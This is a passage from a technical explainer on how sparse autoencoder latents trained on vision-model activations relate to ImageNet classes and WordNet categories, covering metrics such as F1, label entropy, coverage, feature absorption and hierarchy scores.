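The third latent is active on every dog image and no others. Its F1 would be 1 if the images had the label "dog", but it is only 0.5 for corgis. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so a latent like this would have an F1 of 0.017 for any one breed. A latent can therefore match a category exactly and still have a low class F1.

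*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used F1 to compare four types of SAE, each with 200 latents, trained on DINOv2 activations for Imagenette. One was a new type, SpaDE, in which a latent's activity depends on how close the activation is to a learned reference point. SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Neither DINOv2 nor the SAE was trained with labels, so this is stronger evidence for the class claim than a similar result from a supervised classifier. But latents in all four SAEs tended to be active together across classes, and this was widespread in every type except SpaDE.

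A class can also correspond to a combination of latents, none of which is specific to it. For example, if one latent is active on all dogs and another on all short-legged animals, the two are active together mainly on corgis, but neither latent's column in a heatmap would look specific to corgis. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) allows for this by ranking latents by F1 and then finding the images on which all of the top few are active.

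### One latent per class on Imagenette

Averages cause a further problem in Flovik's SAE because its latents can be negative. If a latent is +5 on photographs of church exteriors and −5 on an equal number of photographs of interiors, its mean for churches is 0, the same as if it never responded to churches. This can't happen with ReLU, because no value is below zero.

Flovik regards the cancellation as useful. Latents with an inconsistent sign average out, so ranking latents by the absolute value of their mean finds those that respond strongly and consistently to a class. This is a reasonable way to find one dominant latent per class, but it is less suitable for a full account of what the latents represent, because a latent that separates two kinds of church by sign averages out along with the noise. Averaging the latent's absolute value as well would reveal it.

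In the Imagenette heatmap for the fine-tuned ResNet-18, each class has roughly one dominant latent, which is weak on the other classes. The heatmap for the fine-tuned ViT shows much the same pattern. The pattern is unlikely to come from selecting noise, because suppressing the church latent in the classifier's weights reduced its accuracy on churches in the test set to near zero (a later section covers these edits).

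Some weaker latents were shared between classes. One ResNet latent was often active on churches and on petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. The two classes are not closely related in meaning, so this latent seems to track visual similarity.

The dominant latents are not very surprising, because both models are supervised classifiers and the SAE used their final activations. The heatmaps show that a simple SAE can recover the classes from such activations without being given the labels. This may not hold for networks trained for something else, although the DINOv2 results suggest that it sometimes does.

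The choice of classes limits what the heatmaps can show about categories. Imagenette's classes are mostly unrelated, so we would expect roughly one latent per class whether or not SAEs group classes by meaning. English springers are also the only dogs in the dataset, so a latent for English springers and a latent for dogs in general would look identical in the heatmap, and both could get a perfect F1.

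CIFAR-100 is a better test because it groups related classes. Flovik retrained the ResNet-18 on it, reaching about 80% accuracy, and found that classes shared latents more and that fewer latents were dominated by one class. Latent 19 was still mainly active on aquarium fish, but latent 4 was strongly active on babies, boys and girls. CIFAR-100 puts these three classes in its people group, along with men and women. If latent 4 is much weaker on adults, it is better described as a latent for children than as one for the whole group.

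This is the most direct sign of semantic grouping in Flovik's heatmaps, but it is a single example, and visual similarity could also explain it, since children look alike. The SAE's simplicity may also account for some of the extra sharing.

### Label entropy and the dog latents

With 1,000 classes, a heatmap is too large to read by eye, and researchers often reduce each column to a single number. Label entropy is one such number. Lim and colleagues add up a latent's activation on each class and divide by its total over all classes, giving a share p for each class. The entropy, here in bits, is:

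```
H = −(p_1 log2 p_1 + p_2 log2 p_2 + ... + p_C log2 p_C)
```

If a latent's activation is spread evenly over n classes, its entropy is log2 n. A latent spread evenly over corgis, terriers and huskies therefore has the same entropy, 1.6 bits, as one spread evenly over corgis, Siamese cats and trucks. Entropy depends only on each class's share of the activation, not on how the classes are related.

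In ImageNet, a latent spread evenly over all 118 dog classes scores log2 118, or about 6.9 bits. This is high on a scale that ends at about 10, even though the latent has a clear meaning. A latent spread evenly over 118 random classes would get the same score.

The researcher who trained the 2024 CLIP SAE said in an online discussion that its dog latents had much higher label entropy than its latents for other things, and suggested that the SAE was struggling to separate the breeds. That is possible, but latents that correctly represent dogs in general would also have high entropy. One could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the SAE has separate latents for individual breeds. It had at least one, for Border terriers. Unless most other breeds lack their own latents, the high-entropy latents may simply represent dogs in general.

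The number of images also affects the score. Lim and colleagues calculate entropy only over the images that activate a latent most strongly. With 16 such images, the entropy can't exceed 4 bits, the value when every image comes from a different class. A dog latent whose top images show 16 breeds would get this maximum score. Entropies from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use similar numbers of images.

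To account for related classes, Lim and colleagues also measure the standard deviation of the label numbers. ImageNet's class numbers partly follow WordNet, and its 118 dog classes are numbered consecutively. An even spread over 118 consecutive numbers has a standard deviation of about 34, compared with 289 for all 1,000 classes. A dog latent should therefore have high entropy but a low standard deviation, while a latent for the colour blue should be high on both.

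This works for dogs but not for much of ImageNet, because the usual numbering lists most man-made objects alphabetically. Garbage trucks are number 569 and school buses 779. A latent whose activations were split evenly between them would have a standard deviation of 105, three times that of the dog latent, despite covering only two kinds of vehicle. Olson and colleagues instead use the WordNet tree, which the next section covers.

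### Learning the classes during training

Researchers make all of these heatmaps by comparing latents with classes after training the SAE. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień and colleagues instead use the class labels during training, so that the SAE learns its own version of the heatmap. Alongside the encoder and decoder, this SAE has a *latent-class affinity matrix*, a trainable table of values between 0 and 1 with one row for each of 16,384 latents and one column for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

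Each latent's affinities must add up to a learned budget. For example, a latent with a budget of 12 can have full affinity to at most 12 classes. The budgets average 40 across latents, so a larger budget for one latent leaves less for the others.

For each image, the method scores a class by averaging the active latents' affinities to that class. If four latents are active on a picture of a corgi, three with an affinity of 1 to corgis and one with 0, the corgi score is 0.75. An extra term in the loss rewards a high score for the correct class compared with the others. Training can raise the correct class's score by changing the affinities or by changing which latents the encoder activates.

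The researchers tested three SAE versions that enforce sparsity differently, using CLIP activations for ImageNet. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active latents over a batch of images rather than for each image. The agreement column below gives the average cosine similarity between each latent's class profile from training and its profile on validation images. For SAEs trained without labels, the researchers calculated the training profiles after training. They also used the profiles to classify validation images, without fitting a separate classifier.

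| SAE | Labels used in training | Explained variance | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | None | 89.9% | 0.56 | 76.0% |
| BatchTopK | None | 97.3% | 0.41 | 0.2% |
| JumpReLU | None | 98.6% | 0.29 | 67.8% |
| ClasSAE | True | 93.4% | 0.82 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE Hard | True | 91.0% | 0.85 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE L1 | True | 86.4% | 0.85 | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE Shuffle | Shuffled | 97.7% | 0.02 | 0.1% |

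The control with shuffled labels has the same additions as ClasSAE, but its affinities barely match the validation images and its accuracy is no better than chance. The true labels therefore account for the high agreement. They also account for the poorer reconstruction, since the shuffled version explained 97.7% of the variance and the otherwise identical ClasSAE only 93.4%.

The labels changed how the SAE spreads class information over its latents. In one test, the researchers removed the latents most relevant to a class and measured how much more this harmed detection of that class than of others. With 600 latents removed, the three ClasSAE versions scored between 0.47 and 0.52, while the best SAE trained without labels scored 0.43. With only 20 removed, the ClasSAE versions scored below 0.1, while several unlabelled SAEs scored above 0.4. The researchers attribute this to ClasSAE using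 more latents to represent each class.

ClasSAE may be useful to someone who already knows which classes they want to find or edit. Its loss directly rewards latents for matching the classes, so it can't show whether class-specific latents arise without labels. A clean diagonal in its affinity matrix would mainly show that training worked.

The unlabelled SAEs in the same experiment are more informative on that point. The standard SAE was trained without labels, yet its class profiles, calculated afterwards, were enough to classify 76% of validation images correctly. Its latents must carry a lot of class information, at least for CLIP, whose own training included captions. The 0.2% for BatchTopK is harder to interpret. Stępień and colleagues suggest that accurate reconstruction and class separation compete, but JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK did and still reached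 67.8%. The scoring rule may work poorly for some SAEs.

ClasSAE could still offer some evidence about categories. Its labels don't indicate which classes are related, so if the latents with larger budgets mostly covered related classes, that pattern would have to come from CLIP's activations. *ClasSAE* measures how well latents match individual classes but doesn't test whether the classes that share a latent are related.

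## Do latents match the broader categories that people use?

Label entropy can't distinguish a latent for dogs from one that is active on a few unrelated classes. To test whether latents match broader categories, we therefore have to compare each latent's classes with the WordNet tree. Olson and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on DINOv2, using two measures, *ontological coverage* and *height*.

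### Coverage and height

For each latent, we list the classes on which it is active and find the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Coverage is the share of that category's classes on which the latent is active. Height is the average number of steps up the tree from the latent's classes to the category, so it shows how general the category is. In the toy tree:

| Classes on which the latent is active | Smallest category | Height | Coverage |
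|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | Corgi | 0 | 1 |
| Corgi, terrier | Dog | 1 | 2/3 |
| Corgi, terrier, husky | Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Corgi, tabby | Animal | 2 | 2/5 |
| Corgi, terrier, husky, bus | Object | 2.75 | 4/7 |
| All seven | Object | 2.71 | 1 |

In the fifth row, the bus moves the smallest category from dog up to object, which has seven classes. Each dog is three steps below object and the bus is two, so the height is (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2.75.

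Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a latent for a single class always has full coverage. A latent that is active on every class also has full coverage, because it fills the whole tree. Neither is evidence that latents match broader categories, so coverage needs to be read together with height, which is 0 for the single-class latent and close to its maximum for the latent that is active on every class.

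A single stray class can also lower coverage a lot. The latent for all three dogs and the bus has lower coverage than the latent that misses huskies. The effect is much larger in ImageNet, where a latent active on all 118 dog classes and one kind of bus would have a coverage of only about 0.12. This is because the smallest category containing both dogs and buses includes nearly all of the 1,000 classes.

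The scores also depend on the threshold for counting a latent as active on a class. Suppose a dog latent has a mean value of 4 on corgis, 4 on terriers, 2 on huskies and 0.1 on Siamese cats. If any mean above 0 counts, the smallest category that contains all the active classes is animal, and the coverage is 4/5. With a threshold of 1, the category is dog and the coverage is 1. With a threshold of 3, the category is still dog, but the coverage falls to 2/3. Olson's team used coverage in two papers, and neither states the threshold.

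### Category latents in DINOv2

The team trained a separate SAE, with 12,288 latents, on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. At layer 24, most latents were active either on one class or on many dissimilar classes. One exception was active on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119. ImageNet has 59 bird classes, and 7/59 is 0.119, so the smallest category was evidently bird. The imaginary latent for dogs and one bus has almost the same coverage, even though it matches its category far better, so only height would distinguish the two.

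High coverage was more common in later layers. At layer 36, 90 latents that were active on more than one class had a coverage of exactly 1, including latents for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays). In their discussion, Olson and colleagues write that early layers align better with the hierarchy. This is probably a slip, since their results show the opposite, with little latent activity in the early layers. The team's longer study, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, repeats the results without this remark.

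The longer study also counts high-coverage latents over all 40 layers and compares them with two baselines, random vectors and the individual numbers in DINOv2's own activations:

| Units | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 593 | 479 | 491,520 |
| Random vectors | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| DINOv2's own units | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |

The contrast is large even after accounting for DINOv2 having only an eighth as many units as the SAEs have latents. At the SAEs' rate, we would expect about 60 of its units to be above 0.99.

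However, it isn't clear how much of the contrast is due to categories. A random projection of the activations is usually non-zero for every image, and DINOv2's own units are rarely zero either. Unless the threshold was strict, both would count as active on many scattered classes, so their coverage would be low whatever DINOv2 had learned. An SAE latent is active on few images, so it is much more likely to fit inside a small category. A fairer baseline would keep the number of classes on which each latent is active but pick the classes at random.

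We can roughly estimate that baseline at layer 36 by supposing that every latent is active on exactly two random classes. If we treat the hierarchy as a strict tree, at most 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs form a whole category, so we would expect at most about 12 of the 12,288 latents to match one. Larger random sets are even less likely to match, unless they include nearly every class. The 90 matching latents at layer 36 are therefore hard to explain by sparsity and chance.

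The longer study does not specify whether the 479 latents include any for a single class. The total seems too small to include all the single-class latents, given how common they were at layer 24. If it includes some, the number of latents for broader categories could be between 90 (those at layer 36 alone) and 479.

Even 479 is only about 0.1% of the latents, and the 90 at layer 36 are 0.7% of that layer's SAE. These shares are small partly because there are few categories to match. A strict tree with 1,000 classes has at most 999 categories that contain different sets of two or more classes, so an SAE with one perfect latent for each would still have only about 8% of its latents in this group. If no two of the 90 latents match the same category, they cover at least 9% of the available categories. That is still a minority, but the measure is strict, since a latent for nearly all dogs doesn't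 count.

The categories may be quite small. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale, and five kinds of shark and ray. The animals in each category also look alike and appear in similar places. Olson and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to the whale latent's activity, and the maps appear to highlight the animals rather than the sea. This suggests that the latent does not respond to open water, but it may still respond to any large, smooth, dark body. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so the match with WordNet probably arises because related animals tend to look alike.

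### Feature absorption

Some category latents may miss members of their category because of how SAEs work rather than what the image model represents. In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. A dog latent might activate on terriers and huskies but not on corgis, because the SAE also has a corgi latent.

An invented example shows why training encourages this. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for how dog-like the image is and the second for how corgi-like. A terrier is (4, 0) and a corgi is (4, 3). The dog latent's decoder direction is (1, 0). Here are three possible directions for the corgi latent, each of which allows the SAE to rebuild the corgi activation perfectly:

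| Corgi direction | Dog latent on the corgi | Corgi latent on the corgi | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.75 | 3.75 | 5.5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the corgi direction contains everything dog-like about a corgi, so the dog latent isn't needed to reconstruct one. The encoder can produce this code by giving the dog latent a negative weight on the second number, which cancels its response to corgis (4 − 4/3 × 3 = 0) but leaves its response to terriers at 4. An L1 penalty favours the last row because the activations add up to less. A TopK SAE also benefits, because it can represent a corgi with one active latent instead of two and use the free slot for another latent.

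Absorption therefore lowers the training loss, so better optimisation wouldn't necessarily remove it. It also reduces coverage. The dog latent in the last row is active on two of the three dogs, so its coverage is 2/3, even though the activations represent "dog" equally well for all three. If every breed had its own latent that absorbed "dog", the dog latent might never be active. Absorption could partly explain the low count of category latents in DINOv2, though Olson's team did not measure it.

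One response is to look for a category in several latents at once. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does this for image attributes that people have labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. The method picks the latent that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images it accounts for, and picks another latent for the rest. It stops when adding a latent no longer improves the group's F1 score.

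We can apply the same procedure to the category dog, using equal numbers of terrier, husky and corgi images. A latent active on all the terriers and huskies, and on no other images, has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The method then adds the corgi latent, which raises the F1 to 1. On SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, Klotz and colleagues found that groups of latents consistently matched attributes better than single latents did.

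Matching a category to a group of latents is a less strict test, however. A large enough group of breed latents would match "dog" perfectly even if no single latent grouped the breeds together. A good match for a group therefore shows that the code contains the information needed to pick out dogs, which is a weaker result than finding a dog latent.

Larger SAEs also have more latents to choose from, so they get better matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE with random weights. They then tested whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected across pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this second test, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. A large SAE may therefore seem to match human concepts better than it does.

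### Linking latents into a hierarchy

Coverage compares each latent separately with a human-made tree of categories. We can also ask whether the latents form a hierarchy among themselves, with a general latent for dogs above more specific latents for corgis and terriers. Grandien and colleagues studied this in SAEs trained on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, so the latents did not depend on ImageNet's choice of classes.

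They used each SAE's activity on 500,000 images to draw a graph of parent and child latents. The idea is that if every image with a corgi contains a dog, the dog latent should be active whenever the corgi latent is. For a possible parent p and child c, they calculated:

```
link(p, c) = activation of c, summed over images where p is also active
             / activation of c, summed over all images
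```

They made p a parent of c if this share reached 0.9. Here is an invented example:

| Image | Dog latent | Corgi latent |
|---|---|---|
| Corgi 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Corgi 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Corgi 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Corgi 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Husky | 4 | 0 |

The corgi latent's values add up to 13, but only 7 of that comes from images where the dog latent is also active. This share, 0.54, is too low for a link in the graph. Without the fourth corgi, the share would be 1 and the dog latent would be the corgi latent's parent. The reverse link would still be missing, because only 11 of the dog latent's total of 15 comes from images where the corgi latent is active.

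The fourth corgi is a case of full absorption, and it alone removes the link. The method can therefore miss a real relation between two latents if absorption has hidden it. A link also doesn't prove a meaningful relation, since it shows only that one latent is rarely active without the other.

Grandien and colleagues then removed from the graph latents that were active on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images, top-level parents with fewer than five descendants, and latents with so many children that they were probably active on almost every image. They also removed direct links between latents that were already connected through intermediate ones. For example, if "animal" is a parent of "dog" and "dog" is a parent of "corgi", they removed any direct link from "animal" to "corgi".

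### Scoring the links

In a sensible hierarchy, children should be more specific than their parents. To measure how specific a latent is, Grandien and colleagues use the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. This score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the pairs activate the latent. A corgi latent should score higher than a dog latent because pictures of corgis resemble each other more than pictures of dogs in general. The *hierarchical abstractness score* is the share of parent-child links in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score, and random scores would give 0.5.

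Human judgments partly support the monosemanticity score. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people chose the more focused of two sets of images, and their choice agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1. The hierarchical abstractness score counts a link as correct however small the difference is, so it is least reliable for parents and children that are nearly equally specific.

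Grandien and colleagues also checked their scores on the ImageNet hierarchy, treating each class or category as a latent that is active on all its images. The children were more specific than their parents in 94% of links, so the score seems to work, though even a hierarchy designed by people doesn't reach 100%. They did not test whether the hierarchies they found in SAEs agree with WordNet.

The *sibling similarity score* measures how alike the children of one parent are, using the average encoder vector of each child's top 20 images. Because the similarities come from the encoder itself, groupings that a person would find odd can score well. In CLIP, for example, swimming pools and billiards could score as good siblings.

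Four more scores concern how parents and children behave on individual images. The last column applies them to the five images above, ignoring for now that the 0.9 threshold would have ruled out the link:

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is | 3/4 |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong | 2/3 |
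| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child is active when the parent is | 3/4 |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest active child, on images with an active child | −1 |

The correlation is −1 because the dog latent gets weaker as the corgi latent gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this *soft absorption*, as opposed to hard absorption, where the parent latent is inactive. Soft absorption can arise when the corgi direction contains part of what is dog-like about a corgi, as in the second row of the absorption example above. The dog latent is then still active, but there is less left for it to represent.

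A child latent that is stronger than its parent isn't always a problem. In one CLIP hierarchy, a latent for chickens has children for roosters, hens and eggs. A picture can clearly show an egg but give little evidence that it came from a chicken. The researchers therefore treat these scores as averages over many images rather than rules that each image must follow.

### How six kinds of SAE compare

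The comparison covers a standard TopK SAE and five designs intended to produce some structure or known to affect it, each with about 6,100 latents. Two of the five are Matryoshka SAEs. ArchMSAE nests dictionaries of increasing width, from 96 latents to all 6,144. ActMSAE, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), varies the number of active latents instead, reconstructing each activation from the 64 strongest latents, then the 128 strongest, and so on. EWG-SAE divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. The other two designs are MP-SAE and H-SAE, described below.

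The table shows the number of latents in each graph, averaged over three training runs. The number in brackets is the share of those latents at the third level or deeper. Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images, and its SAEs used patch vectors.

| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 (4%) | 833 (12%) | 854 (3%) |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 (under 1%) | 428 (0%) | 639 (2%) |
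| ActMSAE | 3,341 (34%) | 1,976 (16%) | 2,905 (20%) |
| EWG-SAE | 974 (under 1%) | 465 (under 1%) | 1,096 (under 1%) |
| MP-SAE | None | None | 245 (0%) |
| H-SAE | 6,137 (0%) | 6,137 (0%) | 6,137 (0%) |

Even the TopK SAE, which has no special structure, had about a third of its CLIP latents in the graph. Child latents were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to each other. This supports the idea that general and specific latents can arise together in ordinary training. But parents and children were inconsistent in strength, and children were often inactive when their parent was active.

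The graphs for DINOv2 were generally smaller than those for CLIP. Grandien and colleagues link this to the encoder's geometry. The average similarity between two DINOv2 image vectors is only about 0.01, which probably leaves fewer pairs of latents that are often active together. CLIP's training on captions might also contribute, but the study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

ArchMSAE did better than TopK on most measures of joint activity but mainly learned abstract latents. Its children were no more likely than chance to be more specific than their parents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* had earlier found that in a similar Matryoshka SAE, latents added at later levels tended to match narrower groups in the taxonomy of iNaturalist, a dataset of animal and plant photographs. The two results are compatible because the earlier study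 compared whole levels and Grandien and colleagues compared linked pairs, and later latents can be narrower on average without being narrower than their own parents.

MP-SAE had the opposite problem, since its latents for CLIP formed no hierarchy at all. It chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation before looking for another to explain what remains. Once a corgi latent has accounted for most of the activation, little dog-like content remains for a dog latent to explain, so the two are rarely active together. Accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't require latents that follow a hierarchy, because MP-SAE reconstructed CLIP's activations better than any of the other designs, explaining about 94% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

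The missing graph could be a side effect of how Grandien and colleagues draw links, so they also tried linking latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions or activity patterns instead of the 0.9 rule. For CLIP, this gave MP-SAE a graph of 504 latents, but the links rarely ran from general to specific. The child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links, and the parent was active in only 12% of the cases where the child was.

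### Are the deeper levels real?

ActMSAE produced the deepest hierarchies. For CLIP, its graph had 371 latents at the top level, 1,823 at the second, 949 at the third and about 200 below that. Its hierarchies may be deeper because it is also trained to reconstruct activations from more than 64 latents at a time, so including a general latent doesn't always mean leaving out a specific one.

ActMSAE's advantage in depth depends on the encoder, however. On DINOv2, 16% of the latents in its graph were at the third level or deeper, compared with 12% for TopK. ActMSAE had about three times as many of these latents (315 compared with 102), but mostly because its graph had more latents overall.

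The deeper levels also add less meaning than their number suggests. In the CLIP graph, latents became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but changed little after that. Many siblings at the lower levels were near-duplicates. Grandien and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of images that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. Latents at the top level had an average index of 0.07 with their closest sibling, compared with 0.49 at the second level. About 1,700 latents, or half of the graph, had an index above 0.5. In the DINOv2 graph, about 700 did, or just over a third.

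A chain of four levels might therefore be one general latent followed by several slightly different latents for the same thing. Such near-duplicates are active together by definition, so the fact that parents and children at these levels are often active together is not strong evidence of a hierarchy.

Some links in ActMSAE's graph seem to connect latents for things that merely appear in the same pictures. One parent was active mostly on birds flying against an open sky, while its children included latents for the moon and for plants. Other children had no clear meaning. One group included latents for the placeholder images that websites show when a picture is missing.

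The graphs also agree only weakly with the similarities between latents. For each SAE on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues measured how well the similarity of two latents' top images correlated with the depth of the latents' closest shared ancestor in the hierarchy. ActMSAE had the highest correlation, at 0.25 out of a possible 1, while TopK had 0.19 and EWG-SAE had 0.02. Many latents for similar images are therefore in different parts of the hierarchy.

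Soft absorption affected every design. The average conditional correlation was above zero for all of them, but each had many groups in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. The researchers suggest that solving this may require a less sparse code, which could keep "dog" and "corgi" fully active together.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* introduced H-SAE for language models, and it avoids hard absorption by design. H-SAE has a set of general latents, each with its own small SAE of more specific latents. A specific latent can be active only if its parent is, so a corgi latent under a dog latent could never be active without the dog latent. The SAE represents a corgi as the dog direction plus a correction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

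This worked fairly well on activations from the language model Gemma 2-2B. H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents and had less absorption. It also learned some sensible groups, such as a general latent for marriage with specific latents for engagement and divorce.

The results for images were much worse. Grandien and colleagues trained a version with 361 parents, each with 16 children. The parents were often reasonably clear, but the children were not. For example, one parent covered kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no obvious connection to either, and the top images for one child had nothing recognisable in common. The hierarchical abstractness score was close to 0, which means that the parents were nearly always more specific than their children, when they should be broader.

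A hierarchy built into an SAE can carry little meaning because the design controls when a child latent can be active, but not what it represents. Training rewards a child for any correction that makes the reconstruction more accurate. If pictures of dogs vary in lighting as well as breed, a child of the dog latent might correct for some mixture of the two. It would still score perfectly on activation implication, because it would be active only when the dog latent is.

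The fixed layout may add to the problem. Each parent has 16 children regardless of how many natural subdivisions its category has, and the SAE selects exactly one child whenever the parent is active. A picture of a dog whose breed is unclear still gets a child latent. This rule also automatically makes the refinement frequency high, so a high score isn't evidence that the child refines the parent's meaning.

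The poor results might not apply to every H-SAE for images. This one had only 361 parents, while the language version had up to about 16,000, so each parent may have had to cover too broad a range of pictures. Grandien and colleagues kept the total number of latents similar across designs to make the comparison fair, so their experiment doesn't show what a larger version would learn. They propose a compromise in which people fix the top levels of the hierarchy and the SAE learns the lower ones, but they have not tested it.

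## Do similar classes receive similar sparse codes?

Similar classes can have similar codes overall even if no single latent matches a category. We test for this similarity by checking whether classes close together in the WordNet tree also have similar codes.

### Comparing the codes with the tree

We first compute the cosine similarity between every pair of class mean codes, which gives a *class similarity matrix*. We then count the steps between the same classes in the tree. A corgi is two steps from a terrier (up to dog and down again) and five from a truck. Here are the results for the four classes in the earlier heatmap example, whose latents stood for outdoors, dog, corgi, tabby and wheel:

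| Pair | Steps in the tree | Cosine of mean codes |
|---|---|---|
| Corgi, terrier | 2 | 0.99 |
| Corgi, tabby | 4 | 0.81 |
| Terrier, tabby | 4 | 0.82 |
| Corgi, truck | 5 | 0.80 |
| Terrier, truck | 5 | 0.81 |
| Tabby, truck | 5 | 0.96 |

A rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree. It is near 1 if the closest pairs in the tree have the most similar codes, and near 0 if the orderings are unrelated. In this example it is 0.62. It uses only the order of the pairs, which suits WordNet because a step in the tree has no fixed size. Neuroscientists call this kind of comparison *representational similarity analysis*. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) points out that it works even when two representations have no coordinates in common, so we can use it to compare a code with a tree.

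The code for tabby is more similar to the code for truck than to that of either dog, an obvious error that the correlation doesn't reveal. The strong outdoors latent causes this error and keeps every cosine at 0.80 or above. Centring the codes, by subtracting the average over all classes, lowers the cosine for tabby and truck from 0.96 to −0.40, while the cosine for corgi and terrier stays at 0.89. But −0.40 is still higher than the −0.49 for tabby and corgi, so centring doesn't fully remove the error.

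We can't judge whether 0.62 arose by chance using a test that assumes the six pairs are independent. Three of them include the tabby, so an unusual mean code for that class would affect all three. The problem is worse for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. With that many pairs assumed to be independent, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant.

A *permutation test* avoids this. We keep the similarity matrix fixed, shuffle the class names on the tree, and recompute the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the true order does. Four classes have 24 possible orders. The true order gives the highest correlation, and swapping corgi and terrier gives the same correlation because they have equivalent places in the tree. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.08, and no set of codes could produce a lower p-value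 with these four classes. With all seven classes of the toy tree, the minimum would be 1/210.

On ImageNet, codes that only separated animals from man-made objects would probably pass this test easily. We could look for finer structure by shuffling class names only within each of those two groups.

*Hierarchical clustering* shows where the codes disagree with WordNet. It joins the two most similar classes, then the next most similar pair of classes or groups, until everything is in one tree. With the uncentred codes above, it joins corgi to terrier, then tabby to truck, although the tabby is closer to the dogs in WordNet. As with clustered heatmaps, the resulting tree is not by itself evidence of structure.

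We can also measure what fraction of each class's K nearest neighbours are in the same WordNet category. *Binary Sparse Codes* does this for individual items, measuring what fraction of an item's K nearest neighbours share its label. Each category needs its own baseline because categories differ in size. For an ImageNet dog class, another class chosen at random is also a dog about 12% of the time (117 of 999), while for a bird class it is also a bird only 6% of the time.

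### What the SAE adds

We can't draw conclusions about the SAE from any of these results without running the same tests on the raw activations. If class means of the activations match WordNet just as well as the codes do, the SAE has at most preserved structure that the image model already had. *Binary Sparse Codes* makes a similar comparison between its codes and the original pixels. It measures pixel similarity by both Euclidean distance and cosine, because only Euclidean distance depends on the overall size of the vectors. For an SAE, the activations are a better baseline than pixels because they are its input.

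The codes can also look less structured than the activations. Suppose the first latent stands for dogs, the second for corgis and the third for terriers. A corgi has the code (3, 2, 0, 0) and a terrier has (3, 0, 2, 0). Their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 13, so their cosine is 9/13, or about 0.69. Now suppose that, through feature absorption, the corgi and terrier latents take over the role of the dog latent, which no longer activates. The codes become (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 0), and their cosine drops to 0, so they no longer show that both classes are dogs.

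But the corgi and terrier latents may now both contain the dog-like part in their decoder directions. To see this, we can compare the rebuilt activations instead. Leaving out the decoder bias, which is the same for every image, their dot product is:

```
x'_1 · x'_2 = (W_dec z_1) · (W_dec z_2) = z_1ᵀ G z_2,   with G = W_decᵀ W_dec
```

G is a table of the dot products between each pair of latents' decoder directions. If the corgi and terrier directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.69, the rebuilt activations each have length 4 and their dot product is 4 × 4 × 0.69, so their cosine is 0.69, the same as before absorption. Comparing codes directly is equivalent to setting every off-diagonal entry of G to zero, which treats all latents as equally unrelated.

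Classes can be compared by their codes or by their rebuilt activations, depending on the question. Code similarity shows whether two classes use the same latents, which matters for interpreting or editing them. The similarity of rebuilt activations shows whether the SAE has preserved the relations between classes. An accurate SAE preserves these almost automatically, because its rebuilt activations are nearly the same as the originals. If similarities between rebuilt activations match WordNet but similarities between codes don't, absorption or feature splitting is a likely reason. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the class mean codes gives the class means of the rebuilt activations.

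*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) derives the formula with G and uses it to argue that raw activations can be misleading too. If two networks represent the same independent features along unrelated random directions, their similarity matrices correlate at only about m/n, where m is the number of neurons and n the number of features. With 768 neurons and 24,576 features, that is 0.03. Real features, such as "dog" and "fur", are not independent, so the exact figure won't apply to them.

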